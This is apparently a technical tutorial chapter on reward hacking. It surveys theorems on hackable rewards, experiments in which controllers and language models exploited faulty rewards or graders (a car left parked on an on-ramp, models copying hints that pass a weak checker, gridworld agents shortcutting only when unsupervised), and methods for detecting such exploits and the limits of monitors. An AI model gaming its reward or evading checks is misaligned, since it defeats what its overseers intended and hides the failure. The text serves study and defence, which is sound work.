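Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true objective and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the measured reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

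$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose the controller in the two-room building chooses each morning between three policies. (These are costs, so lower is better.)

| | Measured cost | Cost to the occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Heat both rooms | 12.68 | 12.72 |
| Heat only room A | 6.36 | 262.36 |
| Heat neither | 256 | 512 |

Both columns put "heat neither" last, but they rank the other two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

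If electricity is free and the heaters hold exactly 21 °C, the measured costs become 0, 0 and 256, and the occupants' costs become 0, 256 and 512. The first two policies now have the same measured cost, but the two costs don't rank any pair in opposite orders, so the rewards are *unhackable* on these three policies. This is a weaker assurance than the term suggests, because the tie gives the controller no reason to heat room B.

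Even this assurance fails if the controller can choose at random. A policy that heats both rooms on nine days out of ten and neither on the tenth has an average measured cost of 25.6 and an average cost to the occupants of 51.2. Heating only room A has a measured cost of 0 and a cost to the occupants of 256. The random policy is better for the occupants but has the higher measured cost.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, including random ones, a measured reward is hackable unless it is *equivalent* to the true reward or one of the two is *trivial*. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank every policy in the same order, for example when one is double the other. A trivial reward, such as a constant, gives every policy the same value, so the controller learns nothing from it. The proof covers any plant with finitely many states and actions.

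A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the expected discounted number of visits. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward has one direction in which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small step from a policy's point raises one return and lowers the other. When the controller can adjust its action probabilities freely, some policy has the visit counts that this step leads to.

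The theorem still holds when we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

A finite list of policies may allow no such steps. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that may clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. They also claimed that any finite list has some unhackable reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two policies differ in their visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition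 to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If there are just two policies and their true values differ, a measured reward can only rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it trivial.

The same 2026 paper extends the argument to controllers trained in an imperfect simulator. Even when the reward formula is exactly right, a policy that earns more than another in the simulator can earn less in the real plant, as with the evolved swimmers that gained speed from integration errors. Such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, but short planning horizons limit their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by at most 1 in 10,000. If the controller looks no more than about 101 steps ahead, one policy cannot beat another by more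 than 1 point of return in the simulator and also lose to it by more than 1 point in the plant.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem doesn't show that training will reach a bad policy. Suppose the measured costs were 1 for heating both rooms, 2 for heating neither and 3 for heating only room A. The last two are in the wrong order, so the true and measured costs form a hackable pair, but a controller that minimises the measured cost still heats both rooms.

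The definition of hackability is also symmetric, so it counts good policies that score badly. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little if its reward would undervalue doing so. The definition ignores the size of a reversal too, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

More training can remove bad behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a small grid world in which a learner can end an episode by stepping into a pit. Under its reward function, this is optimal only if the pit's reward exceeds 7.774. With a reward of 20, Q-learning learned to enter the pit in all ten training runs, and an exact calculation confirmed that this was the best policy. With a reward of 5, an under-trained learner also entered the pit, although a better policy existed. The behaviour looked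 the same, and the second case was at first mistaken for reward hacking. Further training should correct the second learner, as it would the robot arm that flipped its brick, but it would only make the first learner enter the pit more reliably.

Stronger training helps when the best policy under the measured reward is also good under the true objective, but it may hurt otherwise. A weak controller may perform acceptably under a faulty reward because it can't yet carry out the behaviour that scores highest.

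### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training neural network controllers of different sizes on the same faulty rewards. The networks' parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. They trained the controllers only on the measured reward, then scored them on the true one.

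In the traffic simulator, the controller sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. It receives the position and velocity of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The pandemic simulator models a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the controller gets test results and raises, lowers or keeps the restrictions, which have five levels. In the glucose simulator, the controller chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

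Pan and colleagues sorted the faults into three kinds. A reward can give the right quantities the wrong weights, use a different quantity to stand for the same concept, or measure the quantity over too small an area or too short a time. They call the third kind a fault of scope.

| Simulator | Fault in the measured reward | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
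| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too small a weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
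| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases as networks grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some network size, and the controller's behaviour became qualitatively different. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

In the best-known case, the reward was average velocity instead of commute time on a highway with an on-ramp. Small networks let their car merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the average velocity higher. Suppose 20 cars would travel at 30 metres per second undisturbed, and letting one more car in slows all 21 to 25. If the extra car stays parked on the ramp, the average velocity is 28.6, even though its passengers never arrive.

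When the pandemic reward omitted political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant imposing restrictions while the public could see little sign of infection, which the true reward penalised.

Larger glucose controllers gave more insulin, which lowered the risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar but raised the expected cost. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units, but the larger controllers' treatment still cost more overall. This is a failure only if expected cost is the true objective, as it might be for a patient short of money. Later work on the same simulator treats health as the true objective and cost as the faulty substitute. Most readers will probably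 find that more natural, which makes the glucose case the least convincing of the five.

A faulty reward can be harmless, as it mostly was in the game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues rewarded controllers for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some controllers exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, so the plane survived without flying anywhere.

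A gradual improvement in skill can cause a sudden change in behaviour when a controller chooses between separate strategies. Suppose merging earns 10 measured points for a network of any size, and blocking the ramp earns more as the network becomes more skilful. When the reward for blocking rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the policy with the highest measured reward switches from merging to blocking, so the true reward collapses though the measured reward has hardly changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pan and colleagues found that the measured reward also rose quickly at the threshold. Perhaps the smaller networks couldn't find or carry out the exploit. Either way, extending the trend from smaller networks would have given little warning of the collapse.

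### Velocity measured only near the merge

Of the nine faults, the scope fault is most like the building with one thermometer. Pan and colleagues introduce it with a city that can't afford to monitor every road, so it measures velocity only on highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. In their experiment, the reward measured velocity only near the point where the ramp meets the highway. True reward fell as the controllers' neural networks grew, with a sudden shift. The researchers also released data for a benchmark on detecting such failures. One of them had labelled 16 controllers trained on this reward as clearly acceptable or clearly problematic, and 9 were problematic.

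The paper doesn't describe what these controllers did. My guess from the reward is that a controller could keep traffic near the merge fast by making cars wait further back, where their low velocity doesn't count. The parked car on the ramp comes from a separate experiment, where the reward used average velocity instead of commute time.

The scope reward also seems to have that other fault, since it measures velocity while the true objective is about commute time and acceleration. We therefore can't attribute the drop purely to where velocity was measured. A cleaner test would use velocity over the whole road as the true objective, then compare a reward that measures velocity over the whole road with one that measures it near the merge.

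### Finer actions, better sensors and longer training

Besides enlarging the network, Pan and colleagues tried three other ways to make a controller more capable, each in one simulator. In the traffic simulator, they rounded the controller's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then repeated the test with smaller steps. As the step shrank, the measured reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

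In the pandemic simulator, testing more of the population for infection gave the controller better information. The measured reward, which left out political cost, again did not clearly change, and the true reward fell slightly. The line follower that ran along the edge of the card had a more severe form of the same problem. An engineer who upgrades a controller's sensors without changing its reward may therefore make its behavior worse.

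The third test varied training time in Riverraid, using a measured reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true and measured rewards both rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the measured one kept rising. Increasing the network's size had not lowered the true reward when the weight was wrong in the same way, so a reward that looks safe when one kind of capability grows may fail when another does.

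Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so five failures out of nine doesn't tell us how often real rewards fail. All the evidence also comes from simulation. Later work has reused their simulators, but nobody seems to have repeated the size experiment on control tasks in 2025 or 2026. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) counted hacking across 15 environments and five algorithms and reports that its frequency depended strongly on how dense the reward was and how closely it matched the true objective. Those counts come from automatic detectors, which would affect the comparison if they worked better on some rewards than on others.

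The closest recent evidence on model size comes from language models, and it is less discouraging about true reward. In two experiments, larger models did better at the real task but still exploited the reward. In the supervised gridworld that Çağatan and Zhao used, the largest model earned the highest hidden score, but a gap remained between that score and its measured reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. A separate panel of judges rated the larger models higher, but the share of newly credited points that the panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in a coding environment, where only the larger models visibly hacked the reward.

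### Why correlation is poor protection

One might expect hacking only where the measured reward has little to do with the true one. Pan and colleagues checked by running a controller 30 times and correlating the two rewards across the runs. They did this for a controller from the first 1 per cent of training and for the one that reached the highest measured reward. The correlation was lower in the trained controller but usually still strongly positive, even where hacking occurred. Among the four settings they tested, only the one that replaced commute time with velocity had a negative correlation. (The correlation wasn't uninformative, since the pairs with very high correlation showed no hacking and those with negative correlation showed the most.)

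Across runs of one controller, the correlation between the measured cost and the occupants' cost mainly reflects outside conditions, such as weather, that affect both. Suppose the controller heats only room A on three days when the outdoor temperature is 5, 10 and 15 °C. The measured costs are 6.36, 4.36 and 2.36, and the occupants' costs are about 262, 125 and 38. The correlation is 0.99 because milder weather lowers both costs, even though room B is cold on all three days. This correlation doesn't show how the two costs change when the controller changes, which is what matters for training. Here, switching on room B's heater raises the measured cost and lowers the occupants' cost.

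Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that requiring a reward to be unhackable is too strict, since almost no reward written in practice would qualify. Designers, they say, imagine some normal range of behaviour and write a reward that works within it. Their definition of reward hacking therefore starts from a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They call the measured reward a *correlated proxy* if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that $\pi_0$ visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than $\pi_0$.

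This fits the parked car well. In ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when average velocity is higher. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so the designer can't use this correlation to predict what happens when a car does.

Under this definition, whether a controller is hacking depends heavily on the reference policy. If the reference heats both rooms, the two costs are perfectly correlated across the three days, and a controller that switches off room B's heater is hacking because it leaves the occupants worse off than the reference does. If the reference heats only room A, the correlation is 0.99, and leaving room B cold is not hacking because it is no worse than the reference.

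### Staying near a reference policy

If the correlation holds only where the reference policy goes, a controller should be safer if it stays nearby. Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise using the *occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They measure how far a policy departs from the reference by

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1,$$

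where $\mu_0$ is the reference's occupancy measure. This is zero if the two match and grows without limit as the controller spends time where the reference almost never goes.

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ now be average true and measured reward per step, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. For any policy that visits only states and actions the reference also visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

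$$\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_0)}{\sigma_1} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_2(\pi)-J_2(\pi_0)}{\sigma_2} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the controller outperforms the reference on the true objective, even though nobody has measured that objective. Training can therefore maximise the measured reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

Suppose the reference spends 1 per cent of its time in some unusual condition and the new controller spends 10 per cent there, with no other difference. Then $\chi^2$ is about 0.82, and a departure of that size can raise the measured reward by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, or about 0.90 standard deviations. The guarantee begins at a rise of 0.78 standard deviations when $r = 0.5$ and 0.39 when $r = 0.9$. When the correlation is modest, then, a departure must raise the measured reward by nearly the most its size allows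 before the guarantee covers it.

The usual penalty in language-model training compares action probabilities instead. It is easier to compute, but small changes in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a controller gave only slightly less insulin than the reference each time, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a general guarantee like the one above.

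Occupancy measures are too large to calculate directly, so the penalty was estimated from the output of a second network, a *discriminator*, trained to distinguish the reference's states and actions from the controller's. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength, using $\chi^2$ for both kinds of penalty.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato garden |
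|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Measured reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every controller did far worse than the reference. Penalising actions prevented this but brought essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference in all four simulators. But one version of it, which penalised visited states and ignored actions, scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than the penalty on actions.

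### What the penalty gives up

A penalty of this kind discourages useful departures from the reference as well as harmful ones. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward improved on the reference by 9.61, whereas the occupancy penalty gained 1.09, about 11 per cent of that. The best variant there, which penalised visited states using a different measure of distance, gained about 21 per cent. In traffic and glucose, the penalty in the table captured roughly 85 per cent of the possible gain, presumably because good policies there look more like the reference. An engineer who lacks the true reward can't tell in advance whether a penalty will capture most of the possible gain or little of it.

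The penalty also preserves whatever the reference does badly. If the reference never heats room B, it never visits states where room B is warm, so the penalty for reaching them is unlimited. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) makes the same point about a related penalty, which works only if the states the reference visits are trustworthy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, retested the method in the same simulators and found two practical problems. Laidlaw and colleagues had chosen the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown, so their results are somewhat optimistic. They had also trained the discriminator too little, so it underestimated how unusual some states were. Controllers therefore still spent time in states the reference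 never visited, where the guarantee fails. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced this.

Liu and colleagues also changed what the controller maximises. They consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the measured one, and maximise the controller's result under the worst of them. Writing $g$ for the rise in measured reward in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain becomes

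$$r\,g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,(\chi^2 - g^2)}.$$

A departure from the reference that raises measured reward as efficiently as possible has $g^2 = \chi^2$ and so incurs no penalty. In the example with $r = 0.5$ and $\chi^2 = 0.82$, a rise of 0.85 in measured reward guarantees a true gain of 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 under the earlier bound. Controllers trained by the newer method had higher worst-case rewards than those trained by the earlier method, and similar true rewards. The higher worst-case rewards are partly to be expected, because the newer method trains for them. The value of $r$ remains a guess unless someone can measure the true reward on some of the reference's behaviour.

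When no good reference exists, a mediocre one can still be useful as a contrast. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a controller on the faulty reward, show a person its runs alongside runs from a mediocre reference, and ask which are better. They then fit a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour it overvalued, and repeat the process. On benchmarks built from Pan and colleagues' simulators, the method matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed far fewer comparisons. The controller can move well away from the reference, but the method depends on the person being able to see what went wrong in a run.

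## Detecting a controller that exploits its measurements

An engineer who suspects that a controller is exploiting its reward will probably start with the training log, which holds every reading, action and reward. Analyzing the log can reveal some exploits, but others leave no trace in it, however long it is.

### Two worlds with the same log

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a limit of this kind for language models. In the training they study, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The program accepts some wrong answers, which they call hacks. They ask whether anyone could discover the hacks from a complete record of training. This record includes the prompts, the answers, the program's verdicts, the model's parameters at every step, and anything one can calculate from these. It lacks only separate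 information about which answers are correct.

The proof uses two worlds. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The checker, the starting model, the training program and its random numbers are the same in both, so the two records are identical at the start. If they are identical up to some step, the model gets the same prompt in both worlds and gives the same answer, the checker returns the same verdict, and the program makes the same update. The records are then still identical one step later, so by induction they are identical at every step.

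If runs with hacks and runs without them produce the same records, a monitor that reads only the record must behave the same way in both cases. A monitor that raises the alarm in 30 per cent of runs with hacks will also raise it in 30 per cent of runs without them.

It doesn't help to tell the monitor that hacks exist. Moya and colleagues construct another pair of worlds, in which every accepted answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Any guess about a particular answer is right in exactly one of them, so in at least one world the monitor is wrong half the time or more. The same pair rules out a guaranteed remedy based on the record alone, since an adjustment that makes wrong answers rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other. (Everitt and colleagues used mirrored worlds in much the same way for their theorem on corrupted rewards.)

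This also applies to penalties for departing from a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee for their penalty relies on assuming a known correlation with the true reward, which is information from outside the record.

Moya and colleagues assume that the checker never changes and never rejects a correct answer. The limit still holds without the second assumption, because allowing false rejections only adds possible worlds. More importantly, the theorem is about guarantees. A person who can do the task can often read an accepted answer and see that it is wrong, but only because their knowledge of the task rules out one of the two worlds.

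### What carries over to sensors

The induction also applies to physical controllers. If two plants differ only in something that never affects the reward or any other recorded reading, training the same controller on both with the same random numbers will produce logs that match at every step.

The condition about recorded readings holds automatically for the language model, because whether an answer is correct has no effect on the next prompt. It may not hold in a building, because a cold room B may slowly cool room A through the wall and lower the reading on A's thermometer.

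Engineers also usually know some physics, which can rule out one of the two worlds. When the controller leaves room B's heater off, the log shows that the heater drew 0 kW. An engineer who knows it is 5 °C outdoors can then calculate that room B is also at 5 °C, without a thermometer there. The open window is harder to detect because it doesn't change the heaters' power, so the same calculation gives a comfortable 20.8 °C.

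Control engineers know this problem as a fault that leaves every output unchanged. Moya and colleagues point out that Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo used the same principle in *Attack detection and identification in cyber-physical systems* (2013): no monitor can distinguish two scenarios that produce identical observations. For a linear plant, add a fault signal $f$ to the equations used earlier:

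$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + F f(k), \qquad y(k) = C\,x(k)$$

Because the plant is linear, its outputs are the sum of the fault-free outputs and the fault's contribution. The fault is invisible if that contribution is zero at every step. For example, in the plant with two separate variables, if the only output is $x_1$, a fault that pushes $x_2$ never appears in the output, however large $x_2$ becomes.

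Two disturbances can also cancel at a sensor. In the leaking-wall example, a kilowatt of heat in one room warms the other by 0.8 °C. If a window opens in room B and loses 2 kW of heat, room A cools by 1.6 °C. If sunlight then adds 0.2 kW to room A, it warms A by the same amount. Once the temperatures settle, A's thermometer reads the same as before, but B is nearly 16 °C colder.

Ordinary faults rarely cancel like this, because nothing coordinates the effects of windows and sunshine. But training keeps whatever behaviour produces good readings, so it can favour behaviour that makes errors cancel.

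### Held-out measurements

The extra information that is easiest to get is often already in the log. A controller may receive readings that the reward ignores, and a monitor can use them. For the robot arm that flipped its brick, a few lines of code that read the brick's orientation would have been enough to detect the flip.

A *held-out measurement* is a reading of the true objective that is never used to compute the reward. For the building, this could be a thermometer in room B whose readings go only to the engineer. If the measured cost falls during training while room B gets colder, the engineer can see the failure on a graph.

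Researchers detect reward hacking by comparing the reward used in training with a separate, more accurate score. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a language model against a weakened checker and scored it separately with an exact one. After 150 training steps, the weakened checker's score was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports something similar for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The robot chose among several candidate actions by carrying out the one that an imperfect checker predicted would earn the highest reward. In a task that involved placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, but the reward calculated cleanly for the same chosen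 actions fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. This was one of the worse cases. Over all 60 cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. The clean figures were needed to distinguish the frying-pan task from the cases where the extra candidates helped.

A held-out measurement loses some of its value each time engineers use it to choose between controllers. If they train a hundred controllers and keep the one with the best reading in room B, they are selecting for high readings there, including any caused by a heater placed beside the new thermometer. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of training, but it adds up if they do it every week.

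### How many spot checks are enough

Measuring the true objective all the time may be too expensive. A *spot check* is an independent inspection of a sample of episodes to find out what really happened. If a fraction $f$ of episodes involve an exploit and the engineer inspects $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a controller exploits its measurements in 2 per cent of episodes, a random sample of 150 episodes will include at least one such episode with a probability of $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95 per cent.

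| Episodes exploited | Chance that 150 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed is about 3 divided by the fraction of episodes exploited. Conversely, if 150 checks find nothing, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 2 per cent of episodes are exploited. For a robot that runs 10,000 episodes a day, that could still be nearly 200 exploited episodes a day.

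The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every exploited episode they check. If they miss half of them, finding one at the 2 per cent rate takes 299 checks instead of 149, so more careful checks can help more than additional ones. If inspectors look at the same camera picture that is used to compute the reward, they may miss every exploit, however many episodes they check.

The sample also has to be unpredictable to the controller. The gridworld controllers that took the short path only when the supervisor was absent would have passed every check that supervisor made.

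Engineers may want to check some episodes more often than others. Suppose exploits make up 2 per cent of all episodes but all of them fall in the top tenth by measured reward. Then a fifth of that top tenth are exploits, and checking 14 of those episodes at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the exploits earn ordinary scores, as a shortcut to a mediocre result might, checking only the top tenth never finds them. As a compromise, engineers can check high scorers often and everything else occasionally. To estimate the overall rate, they weight each exploit found by the inverse of its chance of inspection. An exploit counts as 2 if it came from a group where half the episodes are checked, and as 20 if it came from a group where a twentieth are.

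### Correcting training with spot checks

Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to change how a model trains, and they begin with how hacks spread. Training pushes up the probability of accepted answers, and correct answers and hacks earn the same reward. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which to move the model's parameters to raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. Then $q$ grows exactly when

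$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, and then it counteracts hacking. The second term is never negative and grows with the share of hacks, so an increase in hacking can lead to further increases.

In the simplest case, a model chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, and has a separate parameter for each. The condition then reduces to whether the hack is currently more likely than the correct answer. The share of hacks falls if the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and the hack 0.2, and rises if those probabilities are swapped, but the reward goes up in both cases.

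Hacks can make up a growing share of accepted answers without reducing the number of correct ones, because the model may be getting more answers accepted overall. In a small simulated problem, Moya and colleagues started with two thirds of answers accepted. When 10 per cent of those were hacks, training improved correctness. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. An engineer can't tell from the training record which of these cases applies, because that requires knowing which accepted answers are hacks.

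Spot checks provide that knowledge. The obvious correction is to push down the probability of the hacks that the checks find, but this may also push down correct answers, because one set of parameters produces both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so a small step that makes hacks rarer without changing acceptance must make correct answers more common by the same amount. Writing $g$ for the direction that raises acceptance fastest and $p_H$ for the probability of a hack, the parameters move along

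$$g - \lambda P\,\nabla p_H,$$

where $P$ removes whatever part of $\nabla p_H$ points along $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Hacks become rarer if $\lambda\lVert P\nabla p_H\rVert^2$ is greater than $g\cdot\nabla p_H$, which is the push that ordinary training gives them. The guarantee covers an idealised training process with exact gradients, and it requires the checks to cover every hack the model produces.

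One test of the correction used a small language model that had to turn six digits into twelve by following a rule. The checker covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. Copying the hint was therefore a hack, since it produced a wrong answer that passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 69.5 per cent of answers, and 30.5 per cent were correct.

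| After 20 rounds of training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No spot checks | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Every accepted answer checked | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted answers checked | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Every accepted answer checked, simple correction | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The last row shows the simple correction, which lacks the adjustment that protects acceptance. Both corrections reached about the same accuracy in the end, but the adjusted one got there sooner. After five rounds, 85 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 66 per cent for the simple one.

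Checking a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of only 72 checks per run, but hacks made up more than half of accepted answers at the start, so nearly every batch of checks found some. If only 2 per cent had been hacks, 72 checks would have found one or two, which is very little to build a correction from. The labels in this experiment were also exact, and each answer was a single decision with no later consequences. Neither is true for a building or a robot, so for controllers the result is little more than a reason to try the method.

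### Comparison with a trusted controller

A detector can also compare a new controller with one that people already trust. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this, *Polynomaly*, from the traffic and pandemic controllers they had trained on faulty rewards. For each fault, the trusted controller is a small or medium-sized one with acceptable but not outstanding performance. The detector must identify which of the other controllers are problematic without access to their true reward.

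Pan and colleagues ran each unknown controller and, at regular intervals, recorded the probabilities that it and the controller it was compared with assigned to each action in the current situation. They measured the distance between the two sets of probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities match and largest when the controllers would never choose the same action. They then took either the mean of these distances over the run or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

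The mean and the range detect different problems. A traffic run gives about 27 comparisons. Suppose each is scored from 0 for perfect agreement with the trusted controller to 1 for complete disagreement. If a controller disagrees completely in one comparison and agrees perfectly in the rest, the mean is about 0.04 and the range is 1. If it differs by a steady 0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the range is 0.

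The table gives the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen problematic controller gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Fault in the reward | Controllers (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, velocity measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
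| Merging traffic, velocity instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did worse than guessing on the pandemic controllers, where the range of Hellinger distances did best. An engineer would need some controllers already labelled as problematic to choose between detectors, but an engineer who could label controllers well would have little need for a detector.

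The samples are small as well. When velocity was measured only near the merge, the 16 controllers formed 63 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable controller. A score of 74.6 per cent means the detector ordered 47 pairs correctly, and 57.1 per cent means 36. Moving one problematic controller from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the score by 11 percentage points. The benchmark also leaves out ambiguous controllers, which presumably made detection easier than it would be in real use.

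A more basic difficulty is that how far a controller departs from a trusted one doesn't measure how much harm it does. If the trusted controller heats only room A, a better one that heats both rooms looks like an anomaly. The glucose controller that harmed its patient through many small changes in dose, however, would look almost normal.

### When sensors disagree

In fault detection, engineers often use a *residual*, the difference between what a sensor reads and what a model of the plant predicts from other readings:

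$$r(k) = y(k) - \hat y(k).$$

For room A, the model predicts a temperature of $5 + 8p_A$ °C when its heater draws $p_A$ kilowatts. When the heater is parked beside the thermometer, it draws 0.2 kW, so the model predicts 6.6 °C. The thermometer reads 20.98 °C, and the residual of more than 14 degrees is easy to notice. If the controller turns the heaters off and writes 21 in the record, the residual is 16 degrees. But if it leaves room B cold, A's thermometer reads 20.8 °C, exactly as predicted, and the residual is zero. The method therefore detects a controller that deceives or alters a sensor, but not one that avoids it.

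Noise limits how small a discrepancy a residual can reveal. If a thermometer is typically wrong by a degree and takes a reading every minute, an alarm set at 3 degrees will go off about four times a day from noise alone. Averaging over an hour reduces the typical error to about 0.13 degrees if the errors are independent, so the alarm could be set at half a degree. But averaging delays the alarm by an hour, and a short exploit may be over by then.

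Engineers can also compute residuals between sensors. When a robot spins its wheels in place, its wheel sensors register a high speed, while a camera pointed at the floor registers none. If only two sensors are available, their disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to distrust. A third helps identify the faulty one, which is probably the sensor that disagrees with the other two, provided that no single action, such as writing to a shared log, can affect two of the three.

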